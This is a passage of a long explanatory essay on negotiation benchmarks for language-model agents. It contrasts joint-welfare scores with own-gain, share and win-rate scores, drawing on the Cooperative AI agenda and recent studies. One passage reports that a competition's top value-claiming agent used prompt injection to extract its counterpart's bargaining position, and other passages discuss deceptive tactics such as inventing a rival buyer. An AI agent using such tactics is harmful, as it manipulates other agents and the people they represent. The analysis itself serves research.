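# Negotiation benchmarks for language-model agents: do they reward joint gain or bargaining power?

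## What the 2020 agenda asked of research on negotiation

A negotiation benchmark for language models is a standard test in which AI agents built on these models, the kind of system behind chatbots, bargain with one another. The agents usually negotiate in ordinary written language and receive a score for the deal they reach. Researchers have built such tests since 2023, scoring agents by the price they obtain, how often they end up ahead of their counterparts, or their share of what the two sides gain together. Negotiation can create value and can also move it from one side to the other, so a high score may reflect skill at either. The researchers who founded the field of Cooperative AI made joint gain its goal in December 2020, so their agenda is a natural standard for judging the benchmarks that came later.

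### A sale between two agents

Maria wants to sell a used piano and Tom wants to buy one. Each leaves the haggling to an AI agent. Maria and Tom are the *principals*, the people the agents negotiate for. Maria won't sell for less than €600, and Tom won't pay more than €1,000. These limits are their *reservation values*, the worst deal each would accept rather than walk away. Neither agent knows the other side's limit.

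At a price of €800, Maria gets €200 more than her minimum and Tom pays €200 less than his maximum. The *joint surplus*, the total gain of all parties compared with no deal, is €400 at this and every other price in the range. The price determines only each side's *share*, the fraction of the joint surplus that it gets. A negotiation in which every deal yields the same joint surplus is *fixed-sum*.

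Now suppose that Maria has a van. Delivery would cost her €50 and is worth €150 to Tom, so a deal that includes delivery has a joint surplus of €500. The negotiation is now *multi-issue*, and because the parties value the two issues differently, some deals yield a larger joint surplus than others.

| Deal | Maria's gain | Tom's gain | Joint surplus | Maria's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | €0 | €0 | €0 | none |
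| €800, Tom collects | €200 | €200 | €400 | 50% |
| €920, Tom collects | €320 | €80 | €400 | 80% |
| €860, Maria delivers | €210 | €290 | €500 | 42% |

Going from €800 without delivery to €860 with it leaves Maria €10 better off and Tom €90 better off. This is a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, even though Maria's share of the joint gain falls from 50% to 42%. Going from €800 to €920 without delivery is not a Pareto improvement, because Maria's €120 gain comes entirely from Tom.

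A deal is a Pareto improvement over no deal if its terms are within both sides' reservation values. The *agreement rate* is the fraction of negotiations that end in a deal. If Maria's agent holds out for €950, Tom's agent holds out for €700 and neither gives way, the whole surplus is lost. Both sides therefore have an interest in reaching a deal but opposed interests over its price, a combination game theorists call *mixed motives*.

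### Joint welfare as the purpose of the field

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field for situations like this one, where agents could make themselves jointly better off but may fail to do so. They defined cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, "to find ways to improve their joint welfare". They wanted a precise scope because they feared that the name would otherwise be applied to every kind of trustworthy or beneficial AI.

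The definition takes the parties' preferences as given. Whether Maria's agent pursues what Maria wants is a question of AI alignment, which Dafoe and colleagues describe as a "vertical" problem between a principal and a machine. Cooperative AI deals with the "horizontal" problem between several principals whose preferences all count. Bargaining is a horizontal problem, and Dafoe and colleagues remark that it gets relatively little attention in research on alignment and human–machine interaction.

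The 2020 agenda sorts strategic situations by how far the players' interests agree. They range from pure common interest, where whatever benefits one player benefits the others, to pure conflict, where one player's gain is always another's loss, as in chess, and cooperation is impossible. Between these extremes is a wide range of situations with mixed motives. Pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Machine learning research nevertheless leaned towards conflict. In the agenda's rough keyword-based count, papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent research. According to the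 agenda, two-player zero-sum games offer agents no chance to learn how to cooperate. It asked for training environments in which success depends on cooperative skills, agents can learn those skills, and researchers can measure them.

On this scale, a negotiation over a single price has mixed motives only as long as the talks can fail. Once the parties are sure to agree, they have only the split left to settle, which is pure conflict. A single-price benchmark on which almost every negotiation ends in a deal is therefore close to the type of game that Dafoe and colleagues thought machine learning had studied too much.

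The agenda discusses negotiation in two places. The part on communication describes it as an important mixed-motive setting in which the difficulty is deception. Tom's agent gains if Maria's agent believes that he cannot go above €700, so Maria's agent has reason to doubt that claim. Without a formal procedure for agreements, the parties have only "cheap talk", messages that cost nothing to send and bind nobody. With one, automated systems can search through the possible deals, or trade offers and amend a draft in ways that help both sides, as an agent that thought of the van would. The authors also hope for help from mechanism design, the study of rules that give parties a reason to be honest, and from cryptographic methods that let a party disclose one fact and keep the rest private.

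The agenda's other discussion of bargaining is in its part on institutions, the rules and norms that structure behaviour. Bargaining there covers the methods and protocols agents use to try to negotiate arrangements that improve welfare, and a platform on which they negotiate also counts as an institution. One challenge Dafoe and colleagues name is to understand how to support these interactions "so as to yield high social welfare".

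Neither passage covers who should get how much. The agenda treats cooperation as reaching an outcome that is Pareto-superior to some other outcome the players might have reached, and by that measure a sale at €601 is as cooperative as a sale at €999. It also mentions a looser standard from economics, Kaldor–Hicks efficiency, which requires only that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Even a sale at €1,050 would meet that standard, although it leaves Tom €50 worse off than no sale.

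The agenda also discusses fair distribution, here mostly as a means of sustaining cooperation, since people who think a division unfair may stop cooperating. It cites rules for fair division that address this. One of them maximises *Nash welfare*, the product of the parties' gains over no deal, which is high only if the total is large and nobody is left with little. For the piano without delivery, this rule picks €800.

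### The case for making one agent better

Dafoe and colleagues describe a field that includes two perspectives on cooperation problems. Researchers who take the *individual perspective* try to achieve one party's goals in a cooperative setting, usually by improving that party's cooperative skills. Those who take the *planner perspective* try to raise the welfare of a whole population, usually through policies, institutions or central mechanisms.

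The 2020 agenda includes an individual perspective and does not rule out one-sided scores, which complicates any complaint against negotiation benchmarks. Suppose a team builds an agent to get Maria better terms and tests it by how much she gains. The team can fairly appeal to the individual perspective, up to a point. Maria has a legitimate interest in not being outwitted, and it is hard to see how anyone could improve a bargaining agent without some measure of how its own principal fares.

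The scope of the appeal depends on what "cooperative skills" means. The authors assign understanding, communication and commitment to the individual perspective, and discuss them as ways to reach joint gains. They add that a fully competent cooperator probably has to think about the group's situation as a whole, to see which changes would bring everyone, itself included, to the Pareto frontier (the outcomes from which nobody can gain further unless somebody else loses). Their example is Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, who urged people in international relations to speak for the world and not purely from national interest.

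An agent that proposes delivery at €860 fits this picture well, because it serves Maria and brings both parties to the frontier. An agent that can only raise the price from €800 to €920 also serves Maria, but it leaves the total unchanged. A researcher may have good reasons to build the second agent, and the individual perspective allows for that, but its contribution to joint welfare is much less obvious.

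### Collusion, coercion and the role of rivalry

Dafoe and colleagues warn that cooperation among some people can hurt others, a concern that bears directly on bargaining. Criminals benefit from the reputation systems of darkweb markets, bidders can fix an auction between them, and pricing algorithms may come to collude without explicit communication. Competition often serves the public, which is why societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, from price-fixing among firms to sharing answers in an exam. A benchmark that adds up only the negotiating parties' gains leaves out the harm to everyone else. If the agents of two piano dealers agree on a minimum price, the dealers' joint surplus may be large, but it comes at their customers' expense.

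The 2020 agenda also raises concerns about *dual-use capabilities*, which are skills that help an agent cooperate but also help it deceive, threaten or exploit others. Understanding another agent helps one find a deal that it will like, but also reveals where it is weak. The ability to make credible promises also lets an agent make credible threats. To communicate well when interests conflict, an agent must learn to send messages that others believe are honest, which is also what a deceiver needs to do.

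Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as an actor's effort "to get something from another through threats or the use of force". They write that people generally do not regard arbitrary improvements in coercive skill as desirable. Such improvements may produce an "(undeserved) transfer in value from others to the more coercively competent actor" while exposing society to threats and illegitimate force, and they may make coercion more common. Cooperation at least improves the welfare of those who take part in it, which coercion cannot guarantee.

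Dafoe and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to train cooperative skill without also training skill in coercion and competition. Punishment sustains a good deal of cooperation. The parties to a contract, for example, accept in advance that they will be penalized for a breach. Competition between groups has plausibly driven the great advances in cooperation in both biological and cultural evolution, and it gives learners a curriculum that gets harder as they improve. This gives only limited support to competitive negotiation arenas, because the rivalry in question is between groups whose members must cooperate to win, and one-to-one bargaining involves no teams.

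The 2020 agenda is optimistic on balance. Its baseline hypothesis is that large and widely distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to improve welfare, partly because gains in coercive skill on all sides should largely cancel out. It leaves open which skills favour cooperation over coercion, but offers some guesses. Cheap talk plausibly favours cooperation, since an agent can ignore a channel that brings it no benefit. Commitments that need everyone's consent, such as contracts, may be safer than commitments that one party can make alone. Another open question is whether researchers can build environments that test AI agents' disposition to coerce.

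### Bargaining advantage is not coercion

The agenda only partly supports a general rule that research should not boost one party's bargaining advantage. The phrase "bargaining power" does not occur in it, and the closest passage is an open question about whether the benefits of greater cooperative competence might depend on "distributions of power".

Their warning about transfers of value concerns coercion, which they define by threats and force. Maria's agent uses neither if it opens high, concedes slowly and settles at €920. Refusing to sell for less shouldn't count as a threat, because every seller with a reservation value does the same, and the definition would then make all bargaining coercion. Deception is a less clear case, because the definition leaves it out but they give it as an example of a coercive capability when they introduce the downsides. An agent that invents a rival buyer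 to push Tom up to €920 is closer to what they feared than an agent that is merely stubborn.

One example from Dafoe and colleagues suggests that they did not object to advantage as such. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If both swerve, each gets a payoff of 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither does, both get 0. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a driver who can credibly commit to going straight prevents a crash, because the other driver's best reply is to swerve. The commitment also earns that driver three times as much as the other. As with the price of the piano, the total payoff is the same in every outcome without a crash, in this case 2. They present the example as a case in which the ability to commit helps where talk may fail.

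The rule therefore goes beyond what the agenda says. The agenda supports a weaker claim, that work that only changes how gains are divided does little for the field's purpose, and work that makes agents better at threats or deceit runs against it. The stronger rule needs a separate argument, for instance that hard bargaining causes some deals to fail.

### Differential progress as a funding criterion

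The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research in the field, took the worry about dual use further than the agenda did. Its mission statement commits it to *differential progress*, meaning research that makes significant progress on cooperative capabilities relative to dual-use ones. Cooperative capabilities increase social welfare in a wide range of environments, while dual-use capabilities may not reliably do so because they are useful for things like deception, manipulation or disempowering other agents. Dafoe is a trustee of the foundation, several of his co-authors are trustees or advisers, and Macroscopic Ventures has committed 15 million dollars to it.

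This is a stricter test for a bargaining skill than the definition of coercion. Turning €800 into €920 by patience alone involves no threat or force. But patience adds nothing to the joint surplus of a fixed-sum negotiation, and it can destroy the surplus when two patient agents meet, so it hardly counts as a capability that increases welfare in a wide range of environments. The foundation does not mention hard bargaining, so applying its criterion here is an inference. The criterion also allows a project to advance some dual-use skill, provided that it advances cooperative skill significantly more.

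Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin argued for the criterion in a seminar on 10 March 2022. In their abstract, part of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* (2022), they state that skills that make an agent perform strongly among other agents can harm social welfare, even if those skills are central to cooperation. They also argue that nobody can know whether progress is differential without rigorously defining and measuring it, and they describe their own work on defining and measuring cooperative intelligence as early-stage. Benchmarks could provide part of the missing definition and measure. But a rising score is not evidence of differential progress if it rises just as much when an agent takes a larger share as when it creates more joint gain.

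The foundation's funding priorities also distinguish between a *capability*, which is what a system can do, and a *propensity*, which is what it tends to do. Maria's agent may be able to work out that delivery would suit both sides and still never propose it, because its instructions or training lead it to focus on price. A low joint surplus in a test could come from this or from an inability to see the deal, and the two would need quite different remedies.

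In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, which describes a high-priority funding area, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns applicants that many capabilities are dual-use. It is particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that distinguish desirable capabilities, or uses of them, from undesirable ones. It also invites work on how unequal capabilities affect cooperation, as when Maria has a better agent than Tom.

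The companion area is the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*. Its examples of propensities include attachment to some concept of fairness, the pursuit of social influence over other agents, vengefulness and spite. The same propensity, such as a readiness to punish, can help or harm depending on context. The foundation also distinguishes cooperativeness from pure altruism, because few people would deploy an agent that cooperates whatever the other side does. This is a point in favour of tough agents, since an agent that always cooperates is *exploitable*, meaning that others can gain by departing from cooperation with it. If Tom's agent accepts any price up to €1,000, it never misses an available deal and the joint surplus is €400 every time, but Tom may end up with nothing. A benchmark that reported only the joint surplus would not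 show that loss. The foundation looks for propensities that lead to mutually beneficial outcomes even when exploiters are present, and it refers applicants to the study of exploitability by Mukobi and colleagues, who created the Welfare Diplomacy benchmark in 2023.

In June 2026 the foundation launched a much broader call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) (ARIA is a British public research funder) announces up to 10 million dollars for work on the risks of large populations of agents that different actors build and deploy. One of the four priority areas is realistic testbeds, including virtual marketplaces, so a new negotiation benchmark would fit.

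The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for judging proposals, including fit with the call's research agenda, scientific rigour, potential impact and cost, but none mentions differential progress or dual use. Under potential impact, reviewers consider whether a project would advance scientific understanding or improve people's ability to understand, evaluate or control the risks of multi-agent systems. A reviewer could apply the older criterion there, or under the provision for considerations specific to each funder, but applicants do not have to address it. The foundation has kept the idea elsewhere. Its description of the capabilities area still included the warning about dual use in September 2026, and in July the foundation published a post titled "Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives".

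## What each kind of score rewards

An agent can earn more for its principal by closing more deals, by finding deals that are worth more to both sides, or by keeping a larger share of what the two sides gain. Only the last of these doesn't benefit the other party. Most scores combine the three or leave some out, so two benchmarks can rank the same agents in opposite orders.

### Three sources of a higher score

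Over many negotiations, an agent's average gain for its principal is

own gain = agreement rate × average joint surplus per deal × share

and the average gain of both parties together is

joint gain = agreement rate × average joint surplus per deal.

Share does not appear in the joint gain, because whatever one side adds to its share comes from the other.

The formula for own gain, average surplus times average share, is exact when share and surplus are uncorrelated. Suppose an agent takes 80% of a €100 deal and 40% of a €500 deal. It earns €80 and €200, an average of €140. The formula gives 60% of €300, or €180, which is too high because the agent took a smaller share of the larger deal. Weighting each share by the size of its deal corrects this. The agent took €280 out of €600, or 46.7%, and 46.7% of €300 is €140.

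In a fixed-sum negotiation with a joint surplus of 1, agent X might close 95% of its deals and take half of the surplus. Agent Y might hold out for more, and so close only 80% but take 65%.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Share | Own gain | Counterpart's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 50% | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.95 |
| Y | 80% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

Y scores higher on own gain, and X scores higher on joint gain. Compared with X, Y gets its principal 0.045 more per negotiation and leaves the counterpart with 0.195 less. With a 65% share, Y would keep its lead on own gain unless it closed fewer than 73% of its deals, at which point more than a quarter of the possible surplus would be lost. In general, own gain rises whenever the share grows by a larger factor than the agreement rate shrinks.

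*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Five models from 2025 haggled over the prices of the same 600 products, each as buyer and as seller against all five, itself included. A model's score is its share of the surplus multiplied by its agreement rate, counting only the 400 products for which a mutually beneficial price existed. As a seller, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro closed 91.7% of these deals with a 72.6% share, for a score of 66.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 closed more of them, 95.2%, but ranked lower because its share was only 57.7%, for a score of 54.9%. Most of the difference between their scores came from surplus that GPT-4.1 left to its buyers and Gemini did not. By the same multiplication, GPT-4.1's buyers got about 40% of the available surplus and Gemini's got about 25%.

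Agents that bargain hard don't always lose deals, though. OpenAI's o3 had the largest share among the sellers (77.0%) and also the highest agreement rate (95.6%). It opened at about three times its reservation value, compared with about twice for the other sellers, but conceded faster. As a buyer, Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded quickly and got the smallest share and the fewest deals. The comparison covers only five models, but o3's result is enough to show that a large share doesn't imply a low agreement rate.

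The agreement rate can also reward bad deals. For the remaining 200 products, the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum, so every deal left at least one side worse off than no deal. GPT-4.1 still agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3 over these products. Those sales raise the agreement rate but reduce joint surplus, because the product goes to a buyer who values it less than the seller does.

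Delay can destroy surplus even when nearly every negotiation ends in agreement. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models bargained with one another in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations. They reached agreement in 98.9% of cases and captured 95.4% of the largest possible surplus, ignoring any loss from delay. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic benchmark for rational players. This delay destroyed between 21% and 34% of the largest possible surplus, depending on how patient the parties were. An agent that wins a larger share by stalling may therefore reduce the value of its deals without reducing their number.

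Scoring agents by their own gain ranks them only by how much they take from each other when price is the only issue, almost every pair reaches a deal, and delay carries no penalty. The leading models in *TERMS-Bench*, a diagnostic framework for negotiating agents, closed nearly all their deals but differed widely in how much surplus they extracted.

If a benchmark averages profit only over completed deals, it ignores the agreement rate, and Y beats X by 0.65 to 0.50 however many deals Y loses. To avoid this, Bergemann and colleagues also report averages that count a failed negotiation as zero.

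In *self-play*, a model negotiates with copies of itself, so its average gain across the two sides is exactly half the joint gain. In *cross-play*, it negotiates with other models, and its share can be more or less than half. A payoff score therefore measures only joint gain in self-play, but in cross-play it measures both joint gain and the model's share of it.

### Winning a worse deal

When a deal has more than one issue, a score can favour an outcome that is worse for everybody. Suppose two parties, A and B, can split each of two issues in any proportion. A values all of the first issue at 80 points and all of the second at 20, while B values them at 20 and 80. If they trade, so that A gets all of the first issue and B all of the second, each has 80 points, for a total of 160.

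Suppose instead that A pushes for 60% of both issues and gets it. A has 48 + 12 = 60 points and B has 8 + 32 = 40. Both do worse than under the trade, A by 20 points and B by 40. But A's win rate improves, because a draw has become a win, and its share of the points rises from 50% to 60%.

Own gain gives the right answer in this comparison, since 60 is less than 80, but the wrong one in other cases. If A takes all of the first issue and half of the second, A gets 90 points and B gets 40. By own gain, this is A's best result so far. But A gains only 10 points while B loses 40, and the total falls from 160 to 130, because half of the second issue has gone to A, which cares little about it.

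A benchmark can use such preferences to test whether agents look for trades. The test design in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) gives two agents two issues of 100 units each. One agent values a unit of the first issue at 2 and a unit of the second at 1, and the other agent's values are reversed. If each agent takes all of the issue it values more, their total is 400, while an even split of both issues produces 300. The paper predicts that language models will tend to settle for the even split because it looks fair. An even split wastes more when the parties' priorities are further apart. In the example with values of 80 and 20, it gives each side 50 points, for a total of 100 out of a possible 160.

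### Measuring the result for both parties

Several measures take both parties' gains into account. One is the joint surplus itself, also called *total surplus* or utilitarian welfare. *Egalitarian welfare* is the smaller of the two gains. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, write Nash welfare in a form that for two parties amounts to

Nash welfare = (u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

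where u is what a party gets from the deal and d, its *disagreement point*, is what it would have without one.

*Distance from the Pareto frontier* measures how much possible gain the parties missed. On a graph with A's points on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical, the frontier in the two-issue example runs straight from (100, 0) to (80, 80), then straight to (0, 100). The distance is the length of the shortest line from the actual outcome to the frontier.

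Fairness indices compare the parties' gains with each other. A simple one divides the smaller gain by the larger, so that 1 means equality.

| Deal | A | B | Total surplus | Nash welfare | Smaller gain | Distance from frontier | Smaller ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade the issues | 80 | 80 | 160 | 6,400 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A takes the first issue and half of the second | 90 | 40 | 130 | 3,600 | 40 | 0 | 0.44 |
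| Even split of both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 | 50 | 36.4 | 1.00 |
| A takes 60% of both issues | 60 | 40 | 100 | 2,400 | 40 | 29.1 | 0.67 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 97.0 | undefined |

The trade ranks first or joint first on every measure, but the measures rank the other deals differently. Distance from the frontier is also zero for the 90/40 deal, because nobody can give B more without taking something from A. This measure detects only missed improvements that would hurt nobody. The even split and the 60/40 deal have the same total, but the even split is further from the frontier, so a benchmark that reported only this distance would rate the lopsided deal slightly better.

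Fairness indices have the opposite weakness, since the even split scores as well as the trade although it gives each side 30 fewer points. *Envy-freeness*, which means that neither party would rather have what the other received, has the same weakness. B would envy A after the 60/40 and 90/40 deals, but neither would envy the other after the trade or the even split. It therefore makes sense that *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) tracks the rate of envy-free outcomes alongside the agreement rate. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, pairs envy-freeness with welfare to compare models that divide a set of items.

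Mukobi and colleagues suggest that any welfare measure should rise with every Pareto improvement. Several scores fail this test in the piano sale. When the deal moves from €800 without delivery to €860 with it, total surplus and Nash welfare rise, but Maria's share falls, the fairness index falls from 1 to 0.72, and by win rate her agent goes from a draw to a defeat. Own gain passes only in part, because it never falls with a Pareto improvement but stays the same when only the other side benefits.

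The choice between total surplus and Nash welfare is less clear. In a fixed-sum negotiation, total surplus depends only on whether the parties agree. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), which has models haggle over groceries and other goods, therefore measures a deal's welfare separately from the seller's advantage in price. Nash welfare combines the two. For the piano without delivery, it is 40,000 at a price of €800 and 25,600 at €920, although total surplus is the same.

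Nash welfare also has a technical advantage when a designer makes up the points, because rescaling one party's points doesn't change which deal scores higher. Suppose the designer multiplies all of A's points by ten, which changes nothing about what A wants. The trade now gives 800 + 80 = 880 and the 90/40 deal gives 900 + 40 = 940, so the deal that favours A now has the higher total surplus. The trade still has the higher Nash welfare, because multiplying A's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten.

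One drawback of Nash welfare is that it is zero for a deal that gives one side everything, the same as for no deal, even though one party is better off and nobody is worse off. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes the best Nash outcome for a group using the logarithms of the payoffs, which are undefined at zero, so it keeps every player's payoff slightly above zero.

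Bargaining power still affects Nash welfare through the disagreement point. If Maria has a standing offer of €700 from a neighbour, her disagreement point rises by €100 and the price with the highest Nash welfare moves from €800 to €850. Someone who thinks a good fallback shouldn't entitle Maria to a better price will not regard Nash welfare as neutral.

In practice, these disputes have mattered less than the choice between a joint and a one-sided score. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a safety benchmark based on game theory, compares several welfare measures and uses total welfare in its main results because the measures largely agree. The main exception is the game of Chicken, where total welfare is often the same whether both drivers swerve or only one does. But with the payoffs in the 2020 agenda, Nash welfare is 1 if both swerve and 0.75 if only one does.

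*From Chats to Markets* (2026), which tests buying and selling agents on 160 tasks, likewise finds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks first by total gain, product of gains and smaller gain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is narrowly ahead of GPT-5.4 on all three measures, but GPT-5.4 leads on the benchmark's own overall score, which rewards agents for running out of time less often.

### Creating and claiming value

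The negotiation literature has long distinguished between *creating value*, which enlarges the joint surplus, and *claiming value*, which secures a share of it. In *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986), David Lax and James Sebenius argue that there is an essential tension "between cooperative moves to create value and competitive moves to claim it" (quoted in a University at Buffalo course guide).

In the two-issue example, A and B will find the trade only if they learn that they care about different things. If A reveals that it mainly wants the first issue, B can exploit this by demanding half of it as the price of agreement, which leaves B with 90 points and A with 40. If both hide their priorities to avoid this, they may miss the trade and settle for an even split. The payoffs then look like this, with A's points first:

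| | B is open | B hides and claims |
|---|---|---|
| **A is open** | 80, 80 | 40, 90 |
| **A hides and claims** | 90, 40 | 50, 50 |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more points by claiming, and the same holds for B. But if both claim, each gets 50 points instead of the 80 they would get if neither did. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Lax and Sebenius call this the Negotiator's Dilemma.

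In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a strategy can win most of its matches and still earn a low average payoff. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran a tournament of 204 strategies and recorded both win rate and payoff. The strategy that never cooperates finished ahead of its opponent in 93% of its matches but ranked 203rd on average payoff, because neither side cooperated in 80% of its rounds. Tit for Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move, won no matches because it never defects more often than its opponent, but it ranked 69th on payoff. The strategy with the highest payoff won only 23% of its matches.

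This result favours own gain over win rate, but only because the players met repeatedly and many of the strategies could retaliate. When two agents negotiate only once, neither can retaliate later, so the only penalty for claiming too much is a failed deal. The example of X and Y shows that this penalty may be too small.

The clearest evidence on language models comes from a competition reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). In it, 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then played about 120,000 negotiations, some over a single price and some over several issues. All agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so they differed only in their instructions. The organisers scored value created and value claimed separately, along with speed and the impression an agent left on its counterpart. Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth and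 dominance.

Warm agents reached more deals, and mainly for that reason they created and claimed more value in the multi-issue negotiations, even though they took a smaller share of each deal. Dominant agents took a larger share of each deal, but their deals produced less joint surplus. These are correlations between the tone of the instructions and the results, and warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways.

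The agent that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. It ranked in the bottom 4% for the impression it left on counterparts, which kept it from winning overall. A benchmark that scored only value claimed would have ranked it first. Creating and claiming value do not always conflict. The agent with the best combined result placed in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. It planned carefully before each negotiation and hid its plans from the other side.

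More capable models may improve at both creating joint gain and using bargaining power. According to the abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, more capable agents increased joint efficiency across three negotiation games and also extracted more from weaker agents. If so, an increase in a new model's own gain does not by itself show how much the other side benefited.

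### Rankings that reward harm to opponents

Ranking entrants in a league table also gives them an incentive to lower their rivals' scores. In a round robin, where every entrant plays every other, an entrant can move up the table by earning more points or by making a rival earn fewer. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explains this problem in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* (2026).

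Oesterheld imagines a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players occasionally get a chance to secretly take 100 points off their opponent's score without losing any themselves. A player who cares only about their own points has no reason to do this, but one who cares about rank always does, and would even give up a few points for the chance. He thinks the most principled alternative to ranking is to pay entrants in proportion to their points, but he considers this impractical. Organisers would be paying people merely for entering, an entry fee could raise problems under gambling law, and nobody can hand out prestige in proportion to points.

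How much this matters depends on the number of entrants. Suppose A takes 60% of both issues from one opponent when it could have traded. Compared with trading, A scores 20 points less and the opponent scores 40 less. With two entrants, A gains 20 points on its rival. With three entrants, it gains 20 points on one rival and loses 20 to the other. With 40 entrants, it loses 20 points to each of the 38 others, so the move makes sense only if that opponent is the one A most needs to beat.

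Oesterheld guesses that spite is a minor problem in the simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments held so far, because they offer few ways to hurt another entrant without losing much oneself, and that it generally matters less as the number of entrants grows. He expects complex games to offer more such opportunities. He also notes that even in a large tournament, if only two entrants have a realistic chance of first place and can recognise each other, their encounters are effectively zero-sum.

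Win rate measures how often an agent gains more than its counterpart. A benchmark that reports it, as NegotiationArena did in 2024, scores negotiations in which the two sides' interests partly overlap as if they were pure conflict. If failed talks count as a draw, Maria's agent scores higher by walking away than by accepting €860 with delivery, because Tom gains more from that deal than she does and it would count as a loss for her.

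Some negotiation contests have small fields. In Softmax's *Negotiation Games*, an ongoing contest between AI agents, three players bargain in pairs over books, hats and balls, and each set of six matches has a winner. If the player with the most points wins, each player's bargaining partners are its only two rivals. Scoring the size of payoffs and not just wins, as the leaderboard of the business-school benchmark *PieArena* (2026) does, removes the distortion within a single negotiation, but an entrant still benefits from its rivals' losses.

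Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants at random into two pools. Entrants in one pool play only against those in the other, and the organisers rank each pool separately. Entrants are then never ranked against their opponents, so they gain nothing from an opponent's loss.

Splitting the field makes the estimate of how good each strategy is less reliable. With 40 entrants, each strategy faces 39 others in a round robin. Oesterheld puts the number at 19 after the split, although two pools of 20 would allow 20. Either way, the sampling error in a strategy's average score grows by roughly 40%. This loss of reliability matters less in a larger field, but so does the original problem.

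The remedy also depends on outsiders keeping the two tables separate. If the organisers publish the strategies, anyone can run a full round robin and publish a single ranking. If they publish only the scores, readers may still take the highest scorer across both pools to be the real winner. If entrants expect prestige from either kind of overall win, they again have an incentive to harm opponents. Organisers could publish each score relative to the best in its pool, but a careful reader could compare similar strategies in both pools to work out how the scales differ. Publishing only the ranks would be safer, but it would hide whether second place was close to first. It might also encourage risky strategies, because a near miss would earn less recognition.

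With separate pools, A has no reason to give up 20 points to lower an opponent's score by 40. A still has reason to take the 90/40 deal, because its own points decide its rank. Oesterheld's proposal removes the reward for harming an opponent for its own sake, but not the reward for harming an opponent to get a larger share. Removing that as well requires a score that includes the other side's gain.

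The table below applies each score to A's choice between the trade and the two deals in which it comes out ahead.

| Score for agent A | What raises it | Trade (80/80) or 60/40? | Trade (80/80) or 90/40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | Ending ahead, by any margin | 60/40 | 90/40 |
| Share | Taking a larger fraction of each deal | 60/40 | 90/40 |
| Own gain | More deals, better deals or a larger share | Trade | 90/40 |
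| Agreement rate | Any deal, including a bad one | Tie | Tie |
| Total surplus | More deals and better deals | Trade | Trade |
| Nash welfare | A large total with something for everyone | Trade | Trade |
| Egalitarian welfare | A better result for whoever gets less | Trade | Trade |
| Closeness to the Pareto frontier | Using up every gain that hurts nobody | Trade | Tie |
| Smaller gain ÷ larger gain | Equality, even when both get little | Trade | Trade |
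| Rank by points, single pool | Own gain and rivals' losses | 60/40 with two entrants, usually the trade in a large field | 90/40 |
| Rank by points, two pools | Own gain | Trade | 90/40 |

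## Arenas in which a deal only divides a fixed sum

In many of the best-known negotiation tests for language models, two agents haggle over one price or split a sum of money, so the negotiation is fixed-sum. Joint welfare then depends only on whether the agents close deals that could benefit both sides and refuse those that would leave either side worse off than no deal.

### Why researchers chose haggling

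Part of the appeal is practical. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* that the whole outcome is whether the parties agreed and at what price. A program can read both from the transcript, so nobody has to judge the conversation. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) contrast their numerical measures with those of CompeteAI, an earlier benchmark that relied on language models' judgement. The talks are also short, so researchers can run many of them, and the GLEE dataset contains about 80,100 games.

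Economists have also studied these games for decades and have worked out how rational players would behave. In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount. For haggling, Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that two players who know each other's limits and lose by waiting should agree at once. If the seller makes the first offer, the result is

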